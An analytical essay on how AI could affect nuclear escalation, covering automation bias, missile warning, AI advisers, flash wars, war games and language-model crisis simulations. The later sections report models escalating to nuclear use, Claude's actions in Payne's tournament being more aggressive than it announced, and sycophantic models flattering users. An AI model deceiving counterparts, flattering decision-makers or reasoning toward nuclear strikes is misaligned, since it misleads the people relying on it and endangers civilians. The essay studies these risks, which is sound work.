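Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aeroplane was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. Among those advised by an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background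 and 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Their data are consistent with this, but the differences are small, and counting how often people changed their answers after getting advice is a crude measure of bias because some of the advice was right. People also relied more on advice when the task was harder, which is a concern for crises, where decisions are hard.

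In an experiment on online fact-checking, by contrast, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. But people also made less effort when the AI was confident. A watch officer who behaved like this would be a poor safeguard, because he would doubt the AI without examining the evidence closely enough to know when it was wrong. The study also found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. That policy could be disastrous for nuclear warning, because a realistic training tape would make the AI very confident that an attack was under way.

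Horowitz thinks trust in a new technology often goes through three stages. At first people expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. Accidents and disappointments then create a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match how well the technology works.

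Both errors matter for warning, because officers may believe a false alarm in the first period and ignore software that correctly identifies an alarm as false in the second. Horowitz calls the model notional and adds that slightly too much distrust might be useful in missile warning.

Nuclear warning is unlikely ever to reach the third period, because operators will see plenty of exercises and false alarms but no real attacks from which to learn how well the system detects them. Lin's criteria for lower-risk uses of AI include low stakes, time for human review and clear standards for judging the results. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail meets these criteria fairly well, but software that warns of an attack does not.

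Intelligence reports can be even harder to check than radar signals. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and the military began making plans in response. According to CNN's unnamed sources, AI had played a part in producing the report. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the tech world had missed a real doomsday threat because it was too busy with imaginary ones. "Almost started a war" is probably too strong for what is publicly known, but the case shows how an AI error could cause a confrontation between nuclear powers without involving a missile-warning system.

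### Advice about the enemy

Leaders also want to know what the enemy will do next and how a crisis might end. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research organisation RAND judged that an AI could be giving advice by 2040. Calabria (2026) recalls this judgement in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*. Geist and Lohn thought machines might reduce distrust between nuclear powers, provided those powers found a form of stability compatible with AI. RAND's commentary *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon.

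In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay proposes using AI to map the many ways a conflict could escalate or stop. AI could examine millions of scenarios, while a human staff can study a handful. He argues that an AI adviser shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts what will happen. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also wants the US military to use AI to understand escalation, but opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

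Simulating more possible wars is helpful if it alerts leaders to a danger they had missed. But the simulations all depend on the same model and assumptions, so a million of them provide less evidence than a million independent cases would. Keay reports that human war games support his simulations' results. But he also used insights from such games to design the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

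Better information might calm a crisis more simply, by reducing uncertainty. CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that algorithms that do this are likely to support deterrence. In 2023, Jensen, Atalan and Macias ran games for its study *Algorithmic Stability* with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. Some received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while others did not know what those capabilities were. The rival then followed a script that escalated from a diplomatic crisis to large conventional attacks.

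The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the large attacks, players who didn't know the rival's capabilities chose a significantly stronger conventional response, which they explained as "escalating to de-escalate". In the opening crisis, 60% of these players' moves were mid-level signals meant to probe the rival, compared with 36% in the other group.

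These games tested the effect of knowing about an enemy's AI, not of getting advice from one's own, so they support the case for AI advisers only indirectly. With 29 players, they could also easily have missed a real effect on nuclear risk. The most useful result is that experienced people acted more forcefully when they were unsure what they faced. An AI adviser that reduced that uncertainty might encourage restraint.

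AI might also help find a settlement. Suppose two states are arguing over a naval base and fishing rights, and each divides 10 points between the two issues according to how much it values them. The first gives the base 8 and the fishing rights 2, while the second gives them 3 and 7. Splitting both issues down the middle is worth 5 points to each state. If the first state gets the base and the second gets the fishing rights, they receive 8 and 7. Diplomats can find this trade when there are two issues, but with dozens of issues, software could search through thousands of combinations. The software needs accurate information about what each side wants, though, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

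Some researchers expect AI advice to make leaders more aggressive. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that it may do so by speeding up decisions to use force. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that people who see language models as nearly human may mistake their output for careful or even ethical judgement, and so defer to it more. They describe the models as producing statistically likely text without seeking the truth. This description is a poor guide to how well current models forecast, but deference can be a problem even when an adviser is usually right.

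### When accurate information isn't enough

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that a leader who has accurate AI and trusts it exactly as much as they should may still decide badly. Reports can arrive faster than a leader can digest them. People also experience psychic numbing, meaning their concern doesn't keep pace with the number of victims.

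Their main evidence is a survey experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

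When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the one that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1%, so the comparison did make them notice the difference. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The participants weren't leaders and no AI took part, so the experiment doesn't show how a president would respond to an AI adviser. But it suggests that which options are shown can matter as much as how accurate the figures are. A general who asks an obedient system for "a full range of nuclear options" may get a list that makes one of them look reasonable. Someone has to decide which options to list, including whether to list doing nothing for an hour.

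Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses. Such institutions are weakest where one person holds most of the power. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many of the newer nuclear powers have leaders with this much power, who are freer to act on overconfidence and other biases.

### Would an aligned adviser contradict the president?

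Dictators often receive bad advice because their subordinates fear them. An AI has no career to protect, so it might be franker. But developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. This leads to flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants of the time. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and partly blamed the use of thumbs-up ratings in training. Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. In its experiments,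 people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the flattering model more.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and a quarrel between friends is very different from a missile crisis. But it would be alarming if a head of state became more certain, less interested in reconciling and more trusting of the adviser.

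Suppose a president thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack is under way. His adviser says the data fit an attack, and the president believes this answer is five times as likely if there is an attack as if there isn't. His estimate should rise to about 36%. But if the adviser knew of his suspicion and would have agreed with him whatever the data were, the answer is no evidence of an attack, and his estimate should stay at 10%.

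An aligned adviser would not do this. A president who asks whether an attack is under way presumably intends to find out, so a system that reliably does what he intends must tell him when he is wrong. But if he orders the adviser to stop raising doubts, that is also what he intends, and an obedient system will stop, whereas a human aide might resign or telephone the defence secretary.

In peacetime, governments could test whether an AI adviser changes its estimates to please a leader. They could give it the same satellite data twice, saying once that the president suspects an attack and once that he doubts it, and compare its estimates. They could also require it to present the best evidence against any nuclear option, and ensure that no one person can turn this off. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests with human users for military decision-support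 systems. These measures would help enforce such rules. A leader whom nobody can overrule could still replace a frank adviser with a more agreeable one, and a supplier hoping to keep the contract might make that change before he asks.

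## Does faster fighting make escalation harder to stop?

Good warning and frank advice are useful only if a leader has time to act on them. Many analysts expect AI to take that time away, because a military that finds and hits targets faster than its enemy has a large advantage.

The argument that faster fighting makes escalation harder to stop begins with AI shortening the time between detecting a target and striking it. Each side fears being the slower one, so both speed up. Officers then have more strikes to approve and less time for each, so they approve more of them with less careful judgment. Eventually the two sides' systems respond to each other directly, and they may do serious damage before either government can signal that it wants to stop. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that leaders may feel compelled to authorise responses in advance, before they fully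 understand the situation.

Navies have depended for decades on weapons that react faster than people can. The American navy's Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that acts as a ship's last defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its final two kilometres in under seven seconds, too little time for a sailor to identify it, decide whether to fire and aim. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the gun to explain how short reaction times can make human supervisors a liability.

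But a Phalanx protects one ship and can't start a bombing campaign. Most decisions in a war gain little from being made in seconds. A government deciding whether to bomb an airfield on the enemy's mainland can usually take an hour, because the airfield will still be there. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Paul Scharre of CNAS predicted that competition would eventually push people out of the loop, but that this would take decades.

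### What armed forces already use AI for

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" in the American defence department. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. In its 2026 operations in Iran, it used AI mostly to support planning and intelligence analysis.

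Joshua Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), a Vox article, reports that American forces made wide use of Claude in the Iran campaign, along with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. The forces have also used Maven to send Ukraine dozens of possible Russian targets a day.

American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). That is about one every four minutes. If 20 officers had each spent eight hours a day approving strikes, they would have had about 27 minutes for each target. Five officers would have had less than seven. The amount of judgement that goes into each strike therefore depends on staffing as well as the speed of the software, and a government that wants more careful decisions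 can pay for more officers.

One strike in that campaign hit a school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It isn't publicly known whether AI played a part. In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating says that question matters less than the outdated information that apparently listed the school as a military target. An aligned system that relied on the same information could have recommended the same strike. A similar mistake that killed hundreds of Chinese civilians might widen a war between nuclear powers.

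AI Frontiers argues that armed forces have little use for this kind of speed in nuclear war, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only moderately reassuring, because a government is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

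A president might also keep the nuclear decision but not oversee what follows from it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi imagines a president approving a single option to destroy China's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region would then hunt the individual targets without further approval. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy today, but he thinks people may see benefits in it 30 years from now.

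### The flash-war analogy

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Trading programs had been reacting to one another faster than people could follow. In the book *Army of None*, Scharre uses this "flash crash" to illustrate how opposing military systems might behave, and writers now call the military version a "flash war".

The comparison is useful because prices could keep falling even when every program followed its owner's instructions. A program instructed to sell when prices fell did so, which pushed prices down further and caused other programs to sell. Two navies could get into a similar loop even if their defences followed instructions perfectly.

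How bad the loop gets depends on more than speed. Let *T* be the time leaders need to learn of a clash and stop it, *t* the time between one attack and the next, and *r* the strength of each attack relative to the one before. By the time the leaders step in, the strength of the attacks has changed by a factor of

*r*^(*T*/*t*)

If leaders need 20 minutes to intervene and the two sides fire every 10 minutes, there are only two rounds before leaders can act. If the sides fire every 30 seconds, there are 40. If each round is 10% stronger than the last, attacks after 40 rounds are about 45 times as strong as they were at the start. If each round is 10% weaker, attacks fall below 2% of their initial strength, and the clash has practically ended before leaders can intervene.

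Fast, obedient systems could therefore be safer than slow ones if both governments told them to respond with restraint. But *r* depends on both sides. If one side answers each attack with one 80% as strong, and the other answers with one 130% as strong, the fighting still grows by 4% with each pair of attacks. A government may also fear that a rival will work out its restrained rule and exploit it.

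The analogy between automated trading and automated warfare is imperfect. A trading program can sell shares thousands of times a minute, while a large destroyer carries roughly a hundred missiles and usually has to return to port to reload. Fighting at machine speed would therefore use up the missiles in any one place quickly, though it could sink several ships first. Markets can also be paused and some trades reversed, whereas nobody can pause a war for both sides or reverse its deaths. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in a Chicago futures market gave buyers time to return, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

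CSIS doubts that AI would misread a crisis as the start of a war, because wars are rare and a system that learned from past events would tend to treat them as unlikely. That argument is reasonable for forecasting software, but it doesn't apply to a ship's defences that are set to fire at anything approaching too fast. The experienced players in the CSIS games worried that a rival's automated warning system might misread extra reconnaissance flights. They still considered the flights essential, and relied on direct talks with the rival to reduce the risk.

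Even a flash war wouldn't automatically turn nuclear, because people still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It would leave two governments with dead sailors and a war neither had chosen, and they would have to decide whether to continue. Obedient machines would make it easier to stop, because they would cease fire when ordered, while an angry or frightened crew might fire again. But the order might not reach the machines if the enemy is jamming the radio.

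### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

Armed forces use many of the same radars, satellites and communication links for conventional and nuclear war. Strategists call this entanglement. For example, a satellite that warns of nuclear missiles can also help a navy track conventional ones. An enemy fighting that navy has good reason to blind the satellite even if it plans no nuclear strike. But the defending government then loses part of its nuclear warning, and it can't easily tell whether the attacker's next step is a nuclear strike.

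The last round of the CSIS games included such an attack. The rival used conventional weapons to hit intelligence satellites, major early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and warned that it might have to use nuclear weapons if the players' side struck again. CSIS concluded that states will have to weigh the benefits of disrupting an enemy's networks against the danger of blinding it, especially if the enemy can retaliate automatically.

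Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command or data-processing hubs make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, and that entanglement and complexity raise the chance of inadvertent or accidental nuclear use. AI may encourage networks that are centralised, entangled and complex, since it works best when large amounts of data from many sensors are gathered in one place.

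Aligned AI could make some of these mistakes less common. If a government doesn't want to hit anything that serves the enemy's nuclear forces, it can give its targeting software a list of such sites. The software would check all 10,000 targets against the list, including any that an exhausted officer would miss. But enemies keep much of this information secret, and the software can't spare a nuclear command link that neither it nor the government has identified.

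Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead create a similar problem for the side under attack, which can't tell from a radar track which kind is on board. As Keating points out, Russia has fired its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile with conventional payloads at Ukrainian cities, and China also has missiles that can carry both.

Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, introduced the term "wormhole escalation" in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) for crises that skip stages as they escalate. A war could jump from a cyber attack or a strike on a satellite almost to the highest level of conflict. If so, a leader who is waiting for the middle stages as a sign to slow down may never see them.

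AI could also add to the pressure to escalate by making one side lose faster. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if the United States used AI so well that it was rapidly winning a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. That pressure would exist even if Chinese leaders understood exactly what was happening. In a slower war, they would at least have time to look for a settlement they could accept.

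### How many minutes a leader has

AI Frontiers says that warning and command systems have traditionally given leaders 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. The time available depends largely on where the missile is launched. A warhead travelling 10,000 km, roughly the distance between missile fields on different continents, takes about 32 minutes to arrive, while one from a submarine 2,000 km away takes about 12. These times are calculated from orbital mechanics for the most fuel-efficient path and leave out the few minutes in which the rocket is burning.

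The table subtracts the time taken by the other steps from these flight times. For assessment, it uses the just under six minutes that officials took to judge the November 1979 alarm false, according to Harold Brown's memo. The times for detection and launching are rough assumptions.

| Step | Land-based missile, 10,000 km | Submarine missile, 2,000 km | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to impact | 32 min | 12 min | Orbital mechanics |
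| Satellites detect the launch | 1 min | 1 min | Assumption |
| Officers assess the data | 6 min | 6 min | Alarm of November 1979 |
| Crews receive an order and launch before impact | 5 min | 5 min | Assumption |
| Left for the leader | 20 min | 0 min | Remainder |

The 20 minutes include waking the leader, finding the advisers and explaining the options, so the leader has less time than that to think. If a submarine launches the missiles from nearby, the leader has no time to think. The missiles would take somewhat longer to reach silos far inland, and the country's own submarines could still retaliate after the attack, but a leader in a coastal capital might die before giving the order.

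AI could give the leader back some of these minutes. If software cut the assessment from six minutes to two, the leader would have 24 minutes in one case and four in the other. Vaddi thinks a few minutes could matter a lot to a president deciding whether to strike back at once or ride out the attack.

The extra four minutes in the submarine case might do harm as well as good. A government that has no time to launch before impact has to plan to absorb the attack and retaliate later. With four more minutes, launching on warning becomes barely possible, and military planners might start to prepare for it. The leader would then have to decide in the worst possible conditions. The extra time is much more useful if the government uses it to check the data and keeps its plan to wait.

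Competition could remove more decision time than software adds. AI Frontiers estimates that hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around sensors and defences, leave leaders with less than ten minutes to decide. Satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches the glider, so the defender mainly loses the later radar data that confirm the attack and reveal its target. If officers had to wait 12 more minutes for those data, the 20 minutes in the table would shrink to eight.

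Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar, gave Keating an example in which the software itself leaves the enemy less time. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventional intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. An AI managing the battle reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Herzog said this might give China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear. A ballistic missile travelling 500 km would still be in the air for about five minutes, but detection and assessment would take up nearly all of that time.

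The AI in this example followed its instruction to destroy the target, but an American president might have preferred a slower weapon that gave China time to see that the strike was limited. An aligned system would have to account for how much military efficiency its government was willing to give up to reassure the enemy, and few governments are likely to have decided this beforehand.

More automation also gives the enemy more to attack. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) traces how a missile warning over the Korean Peninsula would travel through sensors, automated processing, data links and command networks before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but also gives hackers another place to delay or alter it.

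### What people did in war games

According to Keating, the 2025 armed conflict between India and Pakistan was probably the first in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons. It was brief, and much of the evidence about how people would behave still comes from games.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) tested the effects of speed most directly. In its future scenario, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

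Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the fighting escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that". Her team had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anyone caring. This was a single exploratory game, and no comparison group played the same crisis with slower machines. The people who run such a game also decide how the imaginary machines behave, so the result partly reflects their expectations.

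*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that teams responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane. The study divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response after a hostile state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a drone, and for three it was a plane whose crew of four had died. All three crewed-plane teams recommended retaliatory military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of this exact split would have been 1 in 35.

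The players' discussions fit this result. One team that had lost a drone agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", while an army colonel said the gloves were off after the loss of a crew. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

These drones flew by remote control, so the experiment tested the effect of removing the crew, not the effect of machine speed. It also covered a single incident with no live opponent, and Lin-Greenberg notes that repeated losses might provoke a stronger response. In another game, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. Uncrewed systems may therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

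The largest experiment, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), studied cyber attacks on nuclear command in 115 games with 580 players. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. A rival first seized a disputed region, and later invaded the team's country and mobilised its own nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for a time, a vulnerability to the same kind of attack, both or neither.

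| Team had | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber weapon only | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

Players who might lose control of their missiles didn't fire them early, which is a common fear about leaders in that position. Many players with only the vulnerability said it made them more restrained, some because they doubted their weapons would work. Overconfidence in the cyber weapon seems to have been more dangerous than fear. More than 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon still included an attack with it in their plans for the second crisis.

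But the vulnerability also led some teams to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the launch, which supports part of the speed argument. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. In a real war, that order could turn a cyber operation into a nuclear exchange. The teams had about three hours for both crises and no opponent who could respond, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with minutes to decide. The cyber weapon was also far more effective than a real one is likely to be.

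Keating took part in a fourth game, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran in autumn 2025. His group advised China's president during a crisis over Taiwan. The group chose to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of all the ships in the area. The hub had been 95% accurate in tests, and the group required a human to give the final order to fire. A few days later the hub malfunctioned and killed American military personnel, and China and the United States came close to war.

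The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such a hub would fail. Assuming aligned AI also rules out this accident, because a system that fires without the order its owners require isn't aligned. That assumption doesn't rule out the other 5%. An obedient hub could still identify a harmless ship as a threat, and officers without time to check could approve the shot. The players' choices are more informative than the accident. Every group kept a human in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, although Keating's group had seen good reasons to hand over some of the work.

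The games' results conflict less than they seem to. Players held back when they had time to talk and nobody on their side had died, and they became more aggressive after deaths or when they thought they had a decisive advantage. RAND's game is the only one of the four in which machine speed drove the escalation, and it is the weakest as an experiment. There is stronger evidence that people want to avoid a wider war, but it comes from games in which they had time to act on that wish.

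A better test would randomly give teams either two minutes or 30 minutes to respond to the same attack. Every team would face a live opponent, and half would have automated defences switched on. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experiments with human players, including some on shorter timelines.

Governments can make accidents less likely without waiting for the results. Breaking Defense describes another game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt rules for avoiding collisions even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke its promise.

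## Do language models escalate more than people in simulated crises?

People made the important decisions in those games, but since 2024 researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, decide what a government does. The models often escalated, sometimes to all-out nuclear war. But most of these studies had no human players, and the two that put people and models through the same crises didn't find the models consistently more aggressive.

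### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of relations among eight invented nations, all played by the same language model. Each nation had its own goals, some of which conflicted, and chose each day from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios: after an invasion, after a cyber attack, and in a neutral world with no initial event.

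All five models escalated early, and none significantly de-escalated later. They also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear actions made up about 0.2% or less of their actions, but for GPT-3.5 in the neutral world that still came to 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, hadn't been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

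In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people directly. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game in which they advised the American president after a carrier group met many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second half, an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to respond to China's reaction. The game had no nuclear options. The researchers then told three OpenAI models to simulate six-person teams playing the same game.

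GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and the newer GPT-4o for only 9. Not all the differences were towards escalation. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for automated targeting. Members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose.

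### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment behind most of the headlines, a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, each side led one of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

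On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its own judgement, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne ranked them on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that was hidden from the models.

Separating announcements from actions made deception measurable. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin to appear, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall.

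GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it had a deadline. In open-ended games its median peak escalation was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline its median peak was 900 and it won six out of eight. In one of those wins, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of the disputed mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and launched a limited nuclear strike that won it the game.

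The deadline may not fully explain the escalation. Payne set deadlines in only some scenarios, and some of those were also more frightening in other ways. One briefing told leaders that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". To isolate the effect of time pressure, he would have to run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions. A person who worked out the game's rules might not have conceded either, because the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

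Accidents led to two of the three cases in which a player reached all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps without the player's consent, and only that player knew it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower action, a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and an accident raised it to all-out war. The prompts included a suggestion to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but no model told the opponent this.

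### What "95%" means

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the best-known figure, 95%, as the share of games with nuclear threats, but it also quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%. Payne's tables largely resolve the discrepancy. Each game had two players, making 42 in all, 14 for each model. The counts below are converted from his percentages.

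| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | All players | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 of 42 | Both sides in 20 of 21 |
| Limited nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 of 42 | At least one side in 20 of 21 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 of 42 | At least one side in 16 of 21 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 42 | 2 or 3 of 21 |

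Twenty out of 21 is 95%, so the figure is correct for both claims. Live Science's 75% is probably the share of players who reached the second row, which is 76%.

The second row may overstate nuclear use, because it counts everyone who chose limited nuclear use or any higher-ranked option, and two of the higher options are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games that went no further, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81%. So both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of games, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in between 81% and 95% of them.

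### Later tests

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, made the other direct comparison with people. They gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of American MBA students had used in four simulations, on Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and an American wildfire. In the three simulations with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions than in the first. The students were in the middle of the range, with Claude and Gemini escalating more sharply and ChatGPT staying comparatively stable.

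The models also matched the students' choices less often as the crises went on. In the first round, the most similar model picked the same action as the students 54% of the time. In the second round, no model did so more than 33% of the time. Testing a model only on the opening of a crisis would have overestimated how closely it followed human judgement.

The largest test, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. In those 76, a model could choose not to escalate, or it could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options and put every question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

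The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers to the escalation questions, with ERNIE the lowest and GLM the highest. Almost all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and a good adviser should take them into account.

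The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. There were no human answers to compare with. Experts might well disagree with one another too, but one expert asked the same question five times would probably be more consistent.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the final move against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. When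 the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

In a further test, the prompt stayed in English and only the language of reasoning changed. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. No commander would expect an instruction to write out the analysis in English to affect the decision, yet it raised Claude's launch rate from 40% to 93%. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

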